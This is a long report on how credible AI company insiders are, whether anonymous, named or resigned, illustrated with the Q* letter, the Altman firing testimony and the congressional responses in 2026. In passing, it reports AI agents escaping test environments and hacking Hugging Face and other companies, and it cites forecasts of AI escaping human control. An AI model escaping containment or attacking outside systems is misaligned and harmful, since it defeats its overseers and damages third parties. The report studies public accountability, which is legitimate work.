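None of these experiments compares an unnamed AI employee with a named one who has resigned. Since those two differ in employment as well as in name, an experiment needs four versions of the same story. In each one, a safety engineer says that the company cut testing of its new model from six weeks to nine days. Only the description of the engineer changes:

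| | Still employed | Resigned |
|---|---|---|
| **Named** | Maria Lopez, a safety engineer at the company | Maria Lopez, a safety engineer who resigned last month |
| **Unnamed** | A safety engineer at the company | A safety engineer who resigned last month |

Real stories usually explain why a source is anonymous, so half the people who get an unnamed version should also read that the engineer feared retaliation. The researchers should use several names, in case readers react to something about "Maria Lopez" in particular. A fifth group should read an article on an unrelated subject, like the hiking article in the 24hr Nation experiment, to show what people think without reading the story.

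The engineer's claim should vary as well. Half of the readers could see the report about testing, and the other half could see a forecast that AI systems will escape human control by 2030. A name may matter more for the forecast because nobody can check it yet, whereas a company can confirm how long a test took. Readers do encounter anonymous forecasts, as in the Axios story about unreleased models.

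After reading, participants should rate the story's believability and accuracy separately, since Matthews found only a moderate correlation between the two. They should then say how dangerous they think AI is and whether they would support a law setting a minimum testing period. Researchers should repeat both questions a week later, because the short-time work op-ed had no visible effect until then. They could remind half of the participants who the source was, as Kelman and Hovland did in 1953, to find out whether people had kept the opinion but forgotten the engineer.

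The researchers should also ask whether readers noticed the name and the resignation, but only at the end, so that the question doesn't draw attention to either. The main analysis should include everyone, even those who noticed neither. A resignation may be easier to notice in one version than another, so if the researchers dropped the readers who missed it, random assignment would no longer make the groups comparable.

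Suppose that ratings in this experiment vary about as much as they did among Matthews' students, and that researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.15 points on a five-point scale. They would need about 1,100 readers across the four versions to measure the average effect of naming the source. They would need about 4,500 to detect whether naming the source matters 0.15 points more after a resignation, because that means comparing two differences, each with its own margin of error. Matthews had 147 participants and Pjesivac and Rui had 620, so repeating either experiment at its original size would not be enough.

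A larger version could test whether readers' trust depends on what the source gave up. Joseph (2018) argues in *National Security Whistleblowing* that harsh punishments can encourage honest whistleblowing when claims are hard to verify, and registered a survey experiment on how laws affect what the public believes. By similar reasoning, readers might trust an engineer who resigned two months before receiving company shares, as Coxon did, more than one who left with the shares. Another version could say that the company had fired the engineer. Readers might take this as a sign of either courage or a grudge.

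If resigning made the engineer more persuasive and being named did not, an insider could quit, stay anonymous and lose little credibility with readers. If being named made the engineer more persuasive, reporters would have a stronger reason to press sources to be named. If neither mattered, the case for going public would depend on what a named person can do afterward, such as answering questions at a hearing.

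The researchers should also let some participants choose which story to read from a list of headlines. In an ordinary experiment, researchers tell everyone to read the story, which hides any advantage a named engineer has in getting people to open it.

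## Whose claims have proved accurate

To learn which insiders were right, someone has to check their claims after more facts become public, because experiments on credibility can't show accuracy. How soon anyone can check a claim depends on what it is about.

### Events, judgments and forecasts

An event claim is about something that happened, such as a company shortening a test. A judgment is about whether conduct met a standard, as when an engineer calls a company reckless. A forecast is about what may happen, such as AI killing everyone.

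| Kind of claim | Example | What could check it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | OpenAI tested GPT-4o for one week | The test schedule, or the company's confirmation | At once, if the company cooperates |
| Judgment | Jan Leike's statement that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | Budgets, staffing and decisions, though people can disagree about what they show | Partly, over years |
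| Forecast | Daniel Kokotajlo's guess of about a 50% chance that AI will be doing all AI research by the end of 2028 | What happens | January 2029 |

Knowing a source's name helps least when the claim is about an event, because other people can confirm what happened. OpenAI's representative, for example, could confirm that the GPT-4o tests took a week without knowing who had told the *Washington Post*.

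Judgments are harder to check, because no single record could refute them. Fortune (2024) reprinted OpenAI president Greg Brockman's reply to Leike, which thanked him and explained the company's overall strategy. Brockman could hardly have disproved a statement about priorities. To understand what someone means by "reckless," readers need to know what that person has seen and what they would count as careful. Readers can learn much of this about Leike, but almost nothing about a source identified only as "a researcher."

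A name matters even more for forecasts, because until the outcome is known, readers can judge them only by the forecaster's knowledge and past accuracy. Even afterward, one forecast may show very little about how good the forecaster is. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Kokotajlo's 50% will score 0.25 in January 2029 whatever happens. To tell good forecasters from bad ones, researchers need many forecasts from the same person, which they can collect only if they know who made them. Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI kills all humans within a decade can be scored only if that doesn't happen, because otherwise nobody would be left to score it.

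Insiders often mix event claims, judgments and forecasts. In their October 2026 letter, Korbak and colleagues wrote that Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, an event claim that METR could confirm. They also made the judgment that dismissals like theirs were "chilling the open culture" at OpenAI. They forecast that nobody could reach superintelligence safely if safety staff could no longer work closely with outsiders.

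Even when a source is named, claims about events can take time to verify. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI answered the three with an internal memo and a public statement. OpenAI holds most of the records that would show who is right about the firings.

### The letter about Q*

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He returned within five days, after more than 700 employees threatened to quit. The board gave no examples, and executives mostly just ruled out possible reasons. According to Fortune (2023), Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff that the firing had nothing to do with malfeasance or with OpenAI's financial, business, safety or security practices.

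The day after Altman's return, Reuters published a much more dramatic explanation of his firing in *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (Tong, Dastin and Hu, 2023). Two unnamed people said that several OpenAI researchers had sent the board a letter about a discovery that could threaten humanity. One of them said that some staff thought a project called Q* might be a breakthrough in the search for superintelligence. It could solve certain math problems, though only at a grade-school level. The sources called the letter a key development before the firing, but also one factor in a longer list of grievances.

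The reporters disclosed that they had not seen the letter, that the people who wrote it had not responded, and that the sources didn't specify which dangers it described. They also said they couldn't verify what Q* could do.

Other unnamed people soon contradicted them. The Verge (2023) quoted a person familiar with the matter as saying that the board never received such a letter and that research progress played no part in the firing. A week later, two people familiar with the board's thinking told The Messenger, a news site, that the board never received a letter and that it was unclear whether anyone had written one, according to AllSides' *OpenAI Board Never Received Warning Letter About AI Breakthrough* (2023).

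Pixel Envy's blog post *About That OpenAI 'Breakthrough'* noted that The Verge's denial relied on one source, against Reuters' two. After The Messenger's story, the denial apparently had three sources, unless The Verge's source was also one of The Messenger's. Counting sources is a poor way to settle this, because the two sides were placed to know different things. Someone close to the directors should know whether they received a letter, but might easily not know whether researchers had drafted one.

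In an early version of its story, Reuters reported that researchers "sent" the board a letter. In a later version, *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023), it reported that they "wrote a letter to the board." If researchers wrote a letter that never reached the directors, both sets of sources could be right about it, but the headline would still be wrong.

One piece of apparent support may have been circular. One of Reuters' sources said that Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, had told employees about Q* and a letter sent to the board. OpenAI replied that Murati had only told staff what the media were about to report, without commenting on its accuracy. If so, reporters' questions may have prompted her message, and an employee may then have passed it back to reporters as confirmation.

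Later evidence supports the existence of Q* much better than its role in the firing. Two people familiar with the project told *The Atlantic* that OpenAI was working on the algorithm and had applied it to math problems, but they doubted that it was a frightening breakthrough. In March 2024, OpenAI published a summary of an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale, which found that the board's decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI had an obvious interest in that finding, but Helen Toner, one of the directors who fired Altman, gave a compatible explanation at a trial in May 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that she described "a pattern of behavior" involving honesty, candor and resistance to oversight, with "no one single cause."

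Reuters' sources were therefore probably right that the project existed but probably wrong about how much it mattered to the board. It is still unclear whether anyone wrote the letter.

### How much a second source adds

Two sources sound much better than one, and they can be. Take 1,000 surprising claims about AI companies, of which 20%, or 200, are true. Suppose that a source makes such a claim 60% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false, so that the source is three times as likely to make it if it is true. (These numbers are invented.)

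| Who has made the claim | True claims | False claims | Chance that it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody yet | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| One source | 120 | 160 | 43% |
| Two independent sources | 72 | 32 | 69% |
| Two people repeating the same memo | 120 | 160 | 43% |

The same calculation is quicker with odds. A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4. The first source's claim multiplies the odds by three, making them 3 to 4, or about 43%. The same claim from an independent second source multiplies them by three again, making them 9 to 4, or about 69%. A second source who had read the same memo as the first would make the claim whether or not the memo was right, so the odds would stay at 3 to 4.

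Two sources are "independent" here if, among true claims, the second is no more likely to speak up because the first did, and the same holds among false claims. Colleagues who know each other well can still be independent in this sense if each saw the test schedule.

Most real cases fall somewhere between two independent sources and one source repeating the other. If there is an even chance that the second person is only repeating the first, the two together raise the probability to 50%, which is slightly above 43% and well below the 69% that a reader might assume.

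Retellings add no evidence. Hetzner (2023) reported the Q* letter in Fortune the next morning, citing Reuters' two sources, so someone who read both stories had still heard from only two people. Denials lower the probability that a claim is true. If a source is three times as likely to deny a false claim as a true one, a single independent denial lowers that probability from 69% back to 43%.

### Who gave the board its evidence

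Reporters also used unnamed sources to explain who had turned the board against Altman. Elon Musk's lawsuit, which accused OpenAI of betraying its nonprofit origins, later allowed a much stricter check of these accounts because it forced several of the people involved to testify under oath and made their messages public.

In March 2024 the *New York Times* reported from unnamed sources that Murati had played an important part in Altman's firing, which until then had looked like the board's own doing. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati says she was not involved* (2024), Murati replied under her own name that the board had asked for her feedback, that she had told it only what she had already told Altman, and that former directors were making her a scapegoat.

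A year later, Keach Hagey of the *Wall Street Journal* published a detailed account of the firing. At a deposition on October 1, 2025, lawyers read parts of it to Ilya Sutskever, the former chief scientist and one of the directors who fired Altman. He said he had not spoken to Hagey and didn't know who had.

| Claim | Who made it | What the court records show |
|---|---|---|
| Murati had written to Altman questioning his leadership | Unnamed sources, 2024 | Supported by a list of her complaints dated September 30, 2022 |
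| Murati had taken her concerns to the board | Unnamed sources, 2024 | Confirmed by Toner, who called the conversations a significant factor |
| Murati never supported the board's actions | Murati, 2024 | Her texts show her trying to reverse the firing, but she had supplied much of the evidence behind it |
| Sutskever had been waiting for a board that would replace Altman | Hagey, 2025 | Confirmed by Sutskever |
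| Sutskever expected employees to cheer the firing | Hagey, 2025 | Denied by Sutskever, who had not expected them to feel strongly either way |

Sutskever's evidence is the most damaging to Murati's version. He had sent the three independent directors a 52-page memo that opened by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying," and he testified that most or all of its screenshots came from Murati. She had therefore not only answered the board's questions but also been the main source for another witness.

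The text messages reflect better on Murati. In *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, Field describes 78 messages that she and Altman exchanged over 14 hours on the weekend after he was fired. In one, Murati hoped that Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, could "help undo this." She testified that her complaints had been entirely about management. Toner was more critical. She told the court that Murati had waited to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind."

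In this case, the unnamed sources were more accurate than the named executive. Each sentence of Murati's reply may have been defensible, but anyone who relied on it would have badly underestimated her part in the firing. She was also the first to sign the employees' letter threatening to quit. Sutskever had thought Altman should go, but he signed too, and later said he did so to keep the company from being destroyed. The signatures were good evidence of what the two wanted by that Monday, but not of what they thought of Altman. People who speak under their own names while still working at a company can be less candid because they have to live with the consequences.

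Toner's testimony may not independently confirm the *Times*' reporting. Murati believed that former directors were the paper's sources. If Toner was one of them, she was repeating her own account in court, under penalty for lying but without new evidence. The 2022 list of complaints, the texts and Sutskever's deposition are therefore better support.

### A named director's claims

Toner made several claims under her own name in a May 2024 podcast, and some are better supported than others. She said that Altman had not told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies. Records could settle who owned it, and OpenAI acknowledged that he was the legal owner, calling the arrangement temporary. She also said that the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Robertson and Lopatto reported in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*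 that she repeated this about herself at trial, adding that she wasn't surprised because she was used to the board being poorly informed.

Toner's claim that Y Combinator, the startup investor Altman once ran, had fired him is less well supported. Paul Graham, who co-founded the firm, said that it had only asked Altman to choose between running it and running OpenAI. Sutskever's memo included a similar claim. He said in his deposition that it came from Murati, who had told him about a conversation with Lightcap, and that he had not checked it with Lightcap. Toner received the memo, though she may have had other grounds for her claim. Because she made it publicly, Graham could contradict it within days.

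The witnesses' accounts do not settle whether the firing was about safety. OpenAI's new board said it wasn't, in an article that Reuters' *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024) summarized, while former directors said that safety concerns had made it necessary. Murati said in her deposition that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no," according to Harrison Dupré's *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (2026). She had checked with Jason Kwon, then the company's top lawyer, and his account differed from Altman's, so she made sure the model went through the review.

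If Murati is right, the directors had a complaint about honesty that involved a safety procedure. People who agree on all the events could still disagree about whether to call that a firing "over safety" or "over trust."

Testimony under oath is also only a claim by a named person, though one who can be punished for lying. The judge said that the case would depend on which witnesses the jury believed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026). The jury rejected Musk's suit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but it was not deciding who had told the board what.

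### What an editor can find out

Suppose that Murati and Sutskever had both anonymously told a newspaper in November 2023 that Altman had misled staff about the safety board. Readers would have seen the claim attributed to "two people familiar with the matter" and, on the invented numbers above, might have thought it 69% likely. If an editor had asked each of them how they knew, Sutskever would have had to say that Murati told him, which would bring the figure back to 43%.

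Editors can ask such questions through the reporter, but they often can't print the answers. Reporting that one of two sources learned something from the other would give OpenAI a strong hint about who the sources are, and mentioning a memo would reveal even more if only a few people had received it. Readers therefore usually see only the number of sources.

Asking sources doesn't always work, because they can be wrong about how they know something. A lawyer asked Sutskever whether Altman had supported or opposed sending GPT-4 Turbo, one of OpenAI's models, through the safety board. "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it," he said, though he had thought he did at the time. He had never asked Kwon. A reporter who asked him "Are you sure?" in 2023 would presumably have heard yes, so a better question would have been "Did you see it yourself, and if not, who told you?"

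The directors had to judge insiders' claims much as an editor would, but with more time and more power to make people answer. Sutskever's memo suggested several people they could talk to, but he knew of nobody who had followed this up. He thought the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. Toner and her colleagues had grievances of their own, so they weren't relying on Murati alone, but much of Sutskever's seemingly independent evidence against Altman came from her.

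### A scored record of past claims

A handful of famous disputes can't show whether anonymous sources or people who resign publicly are more accurate in general. The disputes are famous partly because something went wrong, and the Altman accounts were thoroughly checked only because Musk sued. A record of several hundred insiders' claims, each scored for accuracy once the evidence was available, would settle the question.

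Researchers could collect every insider claim about frontier AI companies made since 2023 in a set of major outlets and in resignation posts, letters and testimony. They would split each story into separate claims, since Reuters' Q* report was right about some things and probably wrong about others. For each claim, they would record whether it was about an event, a judgment or a forecast, whether the source was named and still employed, how many sources there were, and whether the reporter had seen a document. Other people who hadn't seen these details would then judge whether each claim had turned out to be true.

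Accuracy comparisons need to set anonymous sources' claims about events against claims about events by people who resigned publicly. Newsrooms restrict opinion from unnamed sources, so a single accuracy figure for each group would largely measure the difference between facts and forecasts. Judgments might have to go unscored unless someone had stated a standard in advance.

The table should also include unsettled claims, under their own heading. Dropping them would make insiders look more accurate than they are, because a document can turn up to confirm a true claim, but none will turn up to refute a false claim about a letter that nobody wrote.

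Scores would also need updating. Kokotajlo's 2024 complaint about Microsoft testing GPT-4 in Bing would have counted as disputed that summer, when Microsoft denied it. A scorer would now lean toward "true," because TBPN Digest (2025), summarizing Hagey's account, describes Microsoft testing an unreleased GPT-4 in India without the approval of the safety board it shared with OpenAI.

If named insiders were right about events 80% of the time and unnamed ones 70%, researchers would need about 290 settled claims from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need more if many claims came from the same few stories, because such claims tend to be right or wrong together.

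Only newspapers could track the accuracy of individual unnamed sources, because only they know which stories relied on the same source. They could keep those records private and publish totals, such as how many of their claims about events from single unnamed sources had been confirmed, contradicted or left unresolved after two years.

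## What has moved legislators and regulators

Accuracy alone does not determine whether an insider's claim changes policy, and even a claim that nobody can check sometimes changes it. Officials can respond to an insider in four ways: acknowledge the claim publicly, in a post or in answers to reporters; open a formal inquiry, such as a letter with questions and a deadline, a hearing or an investigation; write the concern into a bill; or enact the bill. A senator can do the first alone in five minutes, but a federal law usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, a majority in the House and the president's signature.

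Some press coverage of Coxon's resignation did not distinguish between getting Congress's attention and getting other results. He certainly got its attention, but it is much less clear what else he got from Congress.

### Attention in Congress

Dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, called for urgent action within three days of Coxon's thread, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) in Axios. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, promoted a bill he had written with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, that would require a human-operated "kill switch" in AI systems. Moran asked for "deliberate, thoughtful, and prudent policymaking." Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.

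Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona wrote to the Senate's leaders asking for a bipartisan select committee on AI with subpoena power. In a press release, *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*, his office said Coxon's resignation and Evan Hubinger's estimate of the risk had prompted the letter. This is the best-documented link between the resignation and an official act, because a senator put his own name to it. But Gallego wanted the committee to start only with the next Congress, and to cover jobs, children, elections and energy too. He also wrote that Congress need not settle the experts' disagreements about "timelines or probabilities" before acting, so he may not have accepted Coxon's view about the end of the decade.

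The letter can't show how much resigning mattered, because Gallego's office also cited Hubinger, who had kept his job. His figure of more than 10% was easier to repeat in a press release than anything in the thread.

Other members were unmoved. The top Democrat on one House committee told Solender, on condition of anonymity, "I think he's wrong," and added that people who make extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. Mike Johnson, the House Speaker, said AI companies "can self-police," and President Trump called the danger a "hoax," according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). John Thune, the Republican Senate majority leader, disagreed with the president. "I do think that the threats are real," he told Kight (2026) in *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails*. His view mattered more than most because he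 was helping to write a bill.

### The bill that three senators were negotiating

Thune's partners were Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat from Minnesota. Two Senate aides, a lobbyist and a fourth person, all unnamed, described the terms to Reuters for *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026), published on September 11. Developers of the most advanced models would have a "duty of care," meaning they would have to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. States would no longer be able to enforce their own laws on certain risks, such as the use of AI to design biological weapons.

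Coxon had asked for companies to slow down, but the senators were discussing when a company could release a finished model. A company could obey all of these terms and still train its next model as fast as it liked.

The day after Rozen's story, *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (The News International, 2026) described Cruz as "the co-sponsor of legislation" and credited the thread with bringing the three senators together. Cruz could not have been a co-sponsor, because nobody had introduced the bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) noted on September 14 that the negotiators had published no text, and Roll Call reported the same a day later.

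By September 29 the talks were at a standstill, as Cruz and Klobuchar both said on the record to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. Cruz said there was no bipartisan agreement yet, so the committee could not take up the bill until between the election and the new Congress. In late November, Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii was still attacking colleagues who say "we will take this up next year." The three senators had apparently not introduced the bill by early December.

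Several things got in the way. The House planned to sit for only one week before the November 3 election. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wanted independent testing and opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was weak. According to the financial news service Newsquawk, the Washington newsletter Punchbowl reported that the three had once been close to proposing a bill but had put it on hold because of disagreements with Anthropic. Punchbowl's unnamed sources said Anthropic wanted companies to disclose risks publicly and objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek injunctions. If that is right, Anthropic had more influence over the bill's details than Coxon, who had left the company.

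### Did Coxon cause the talks?

The strongest claim for his influence came from Semafor on September 10. According to the summary in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026), people with knowledge of the negotiations said that his resignation had largely motivated the bill. Semafor did not name them, so the best evidence that a named insider moved the Senate comes from anonymous sources. Readers can't tell whether the sources worked for Thune, Cruz, Klobuchar or a lobbying firm, or whether one had heard it from another.

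The sources may also have wanted to help the bill pass. They told Semafor that it was the only realistic chance of passing AI safety legislation before the election, and linking it to a warning that had just had more than 100 million views would make it sound more urgent. "Largely motivated" is also an interpretation of three other people's reasons, which AP's and the *Times*' rules would discourage reporters from taking from an unnamed source.

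A bigger problem for the claim is that work on the bill was already under way before Coxon resigned, so she can't have started it. *US AI bill on horizon with Senate leader as cosponsor* (Whitford, 2026) reports that on July 30, nearly six weeks before her resignation, Klobuchar said at a hearing that she and Thune would advance a bill on AI risks "immediately" after the August recess. Aides told Roll Call that the bill built on similar legislation the two had moved through committee in the previous Congress.

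He may have made it more urgent, or persuaded Cruz to join. Before the August recess, Cruz had canceled a committee session on AI, saying he wanted to focus on child safety. In September he wrote on X that he was working with Klobuchar and Thune on catastrophic risks. A committee chair largely controls whether a bill gets a committee vote, so winning Cruz over would have mattered. But a lot had happened over the summer, and Cruz could have changed his mind for other reasons.

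### The summer's other causes

Lawmakers responded to the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents well before anybody resigned. In August, 51 House Democrats signed letters asking OpenAI and Anthropic how their agents had escaped test environments and hacked other companies, and called for hearings (Stanciuc, 2026, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*). Senate Democrats wrote to the Trump administration the same month, saying of the attack, "Last month provided a dramatic example of these potential risks" (Washington Examiner, *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models*).

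The reasons that members of Congress gave under their own names are better evidence than Semafor's sources:

| Who acted | What they did | Reason they gave |
|---|---|---|
| Rep. Lori Trahan | Backed a House bill on frontier AI with Rep. Jay Obernolte | Anthropic's announcement of what its Mythos model could do in cybersecurity |
| 51 House Democrats | Sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic and called for hearings | AI agents escaping tests and hacking companies |
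| Sen. Ruben Gallego | Asked for a select committee | Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's estimate |
| Sen. Josh Hawley | Sent OpenAI 16 questions and planned an investigation | The Hugging Face attack |
| Sens. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal | Asked for a vote on their bill to test advanced AI | Swarms of AI agents hacking public websites |

Trahan's reason comes from a commentary by LawAI, a legal research institute, and the Hawley and Blumenthal letter comes from Solender (2026), *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. In four of the five cases, the stated reason was something an AI system had done or could do, and only Gallego cited an insider. But politicians don't always give their real reasons, and it is safer for a Republican to cite a hacking incident than a 27-year-old whose politics have become a news story.

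The bills in the table that had text were older than the resignation. Hawley and Blumenthal had introduced theirs in September 2025. Solender wrote that the insiders' warnings had "breathed new life into existing bipartisan proposals," which fits the dates much better than the warnings having led to new ones. That week also brought a new caucus on AI and small businesses and a plan for a select committee, neither of which would regulate anyone.

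The attack and the resignation probably reinforced each other. In a September 16 letter to the Senate, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition of advocacy groups similarly argued that the summer's incidents and "multiple whistleblower accounts" together demanded a strong response. Rozen also listed hacking by AI agents and warnings from departing researchers as sources of pressure, without ranking them.

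On September 9, the day after the thread, OpenAI emailed congressional offices urging them to "act now to pass foundational AI safety legislation," and its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, published a strategy that included mandatory national safety requirements. Altman had already been visiting congressional leaders in June to argue for mandatory review of models, according to Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal*, so the September push may not have been a response to Coxon. If it partly was, as the timing suggests, he influenced Congress through a company he had criticized.

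The coming election made lawmakers more eager to talk about AI but less able to act on it. Many Democrats said they would deal with AI in 2027 if they won a majority, which let them criticize Republicans without agreeing on a bill. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, judged on September 16 that the chance to act before the election had essentially gone. Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana was trying to pass a kill-switch bill by unanimous consent, which a single objection can block, but he thought a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the election.

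By early December, Congress had enacted none of these proposals. Coxon's thread probably raised the priority of an existing bill for about three weeks.

### A hearing in New York

Coxon had a more concrete effect on a city government. Julie Menin, Speaker of the New York City Council, invited him to testify on October 5 with representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026), a Bloomberg story. Unnamed people told Bloomberg about the invitation, but readers did not have to rely on them alone because Coxon confirmed that he would attend.

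Menin had publicly urged AI whistleblowers to testify, but Coxon's presence wasn't enough to bring the companies to the hearing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to come only after Menin's office warned them that they could face subpoenas, and the council subpoenaed SpaceX's AI unit when it didn't respond. In one of the more revealing moments of the hearing, the companies couldn't tell the council how big the risk of losing control is. The council obtained that testimony at least as much through the threat of subpoenas as through a resignation.

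At the council, the insiders also testified on existing bills, which they had not done in the Senate. One bill, sponsored by Menin, would give whistleblowers who report an AI company's violation a share of any penalties the city recovers from the company. Others would require outside validation of some systems before anyone uses them in the city, and let people harmed by AI sue developers in some circumstances. But a city can regulate only a small part of what worried Coxon, who wanted an international agreement.

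### The complaint to the securities regulator

The clearest case of unnamed insiders getting an official response began on July 13, 2024, when the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about the company's contracts. SEC rules forbid companies to stop people from reporting possible violations of securities law to it. The whistleblowers said OpenAI's agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to waive the rewards the SEC pays for good tips. They asked the SEC to make OpenAI hand over every such agreement and to fine it for each improper one. OpenAI replied that its policies protected employees' right to make such disclosures.

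The office of Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican who has worked on whistleblower law for decades, gave reporters a copy of the whistleblowers' letter. Three sets of legislators then wrote to Sam Altman within a month:

| Date in 2024 | Who wrote | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| July 22 | Senator Schatz and four colleagues | Answers on safety commitments, non-disparagement agreements and government testing of the next model |
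| August 1 | Senator Grassley | Copies of OpenAI's employment, severance and confidentiality agreements |
| August 8 | Senator Elizabeth Warren and Rep. Trahan | Answers on how OpenAI treats whistleblowers and handles safety and conflicts of interest |

The five senators also asked whether OpenAI would honor its promise to spend 20% of its computing power on safety research, which unnamed sources had told Fortune it was not keeping. They wrote ten days after the *Post*'s story on the rushed GPT-4o tests, which also relied on unnamed people. Named insiders had made an inquiry more likely too, since Leike had resigned in May and Kokotajlo had helped publish the Right to Warn letter in June, but anonymous sources supplied most of the specific facts that the senators asked about.

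Altman answered publicly on August 1. He said that OpenAI would put at least 20% of its computing resources into safety work across the company, that it had voided the non-disparagement terms, and that it was arranging to give the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, early access to its next model. The 20% commitment was looser than the original, which had promised that share to Leike's team for a narrower purpose. Still, Congress got less from most of its later questions to AI companies.

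Anonymity did little to weaken these whistleblowers' complaint because it was about contracts. Vox had already published some of OpenAI's exit documents in May, and a senator could see what a clause forbade by reading it, without knowing who had sent it. Senators had similarly questioned Facebook about its own slides before Frances Haugen gave her name. Senator Gallego could not have checked Coxon's report of his colleagues' fears this way.

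In May 2025, ten months after the complaint, Grassley introduced a federal bill to protect AI whistleblowers. He had asked OpenAI about the same subject in between, so the complaint very likely influenced him, though he had sponsored many whistleblower bills before OpenAI existed. The bill was not law in September 2026, when ARI's coalition was still listing whistleblower protections among the measures that "deserve Congress's attention." It is harder to establish what the SEC did, because it normally keeps its investigations confidential. Outsiders usually learn of one only if it ends in a penalty or the company discloses it.

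### Senators respond to two dozen unnamed sources

Unnamed sources can also win attention without documents. In November 2026, Axios cited more than two dozen people on fears about unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic. Four senators called for action within about a day, Mills (2026) reported in *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter*. None of the four seems to have been troubled by the sources' anonymity. "The people inside AI companies are sounding the alarm," said Mark Kelly of Arizona, who wanted independent examiners placed in the companies.

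Four senators are far fewer than the dozens of members who responded to Coxon, though Mills may have mentioned only the most prominent. At least two of the four needed little persuading, since Sanders had announced a bill in September to pause advanced AI and Schatz had led the 2024 letter to Altman. Mills reported no new inquiry or bill. Kelly's idea of examiners could become one, but the Axios story named no particular model or test he could ask the companies about.

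Timing also helped Axios. Senators already had reasons to believe its sources because there had been break-ins that summer and warnings from named people that autumn. A similar story in 2023 might have had no effect.

### How investigators treat unsigned reports

Senators can respond to a newspaper story whatever they think of its sources, but someone who receives an unsigned allegation directly has to decide whether to spend time and money investigating it. Hunton and Rose (2011), in *Effects of Anonymous Whistle-Blowing and Perceived Reputation Threats on Investigations*, asked members of corporate audit committees, the board members who oversee a company's accounts, to make this decision. The directors found allegations less credible when the whistleblower was anonymous, and set aside fewer resources to investigate them.

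This result needs more caution than most because James Hunton was the lead researcher. Bentley University concluded in 2014 that he had fabricated the data in two other papers, and journals have since retracted more than 30 of his articles. The 2020 experiment, in which professional investigators also rated anonymous whistleblowers as less credible, is safer support for the same conclusion.

If the pattern is real, it should worry employees who use internal hotlines. OpenAI's hotline sends anonymous concerns to people at the company, who have a reputation to protect and can use a doubtful source as an excuse not to look further. A Senate office has the opposite incentive, because a senator loses nothing if a complaint embarrasses OpenAI. The behavior of audit committees may therefore be a poor guide to how legislators behave.

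Beri and Baker (2026) drew on 30 cases to recommend that insiders be able to report to officials anonymously. This is consistent with the experiments, because officials may believe an anonymous report less and still learn more overall if most of the people who send one would otherwise have said nothing. To use invented numbers, suppose that 100 employees at various companies each know about a skipped safety test. If 10 would report it by name and officials would investigate 60% of those reports, officials would open 6 investigations. If 30 would report it anonymously and officials would investigate only 30%, they would open 9.

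The argument fails if anonymous reports are false much more often than named ones, because investigators would waste time on them and start to ignore the channel. Case studies reveal little about how often anonymous reports are false, because researchers usually find cases that became public, and baseless complaints that officials quietly drop seldom become public.

Officials can also question an anonymous source if they have a way to reply. An unsigned letter doesn't give them one, but a complaint sent through a lawyer or a secure message system lets an investigator ask for dates, documents and other witnesses while the employee's name stays secret. The SEC accepts anonymous tips through lawyers. Because sources who report this way can be questioned, testifying by name loses one of its main advantages.

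### From the Right to Warn letter to California law

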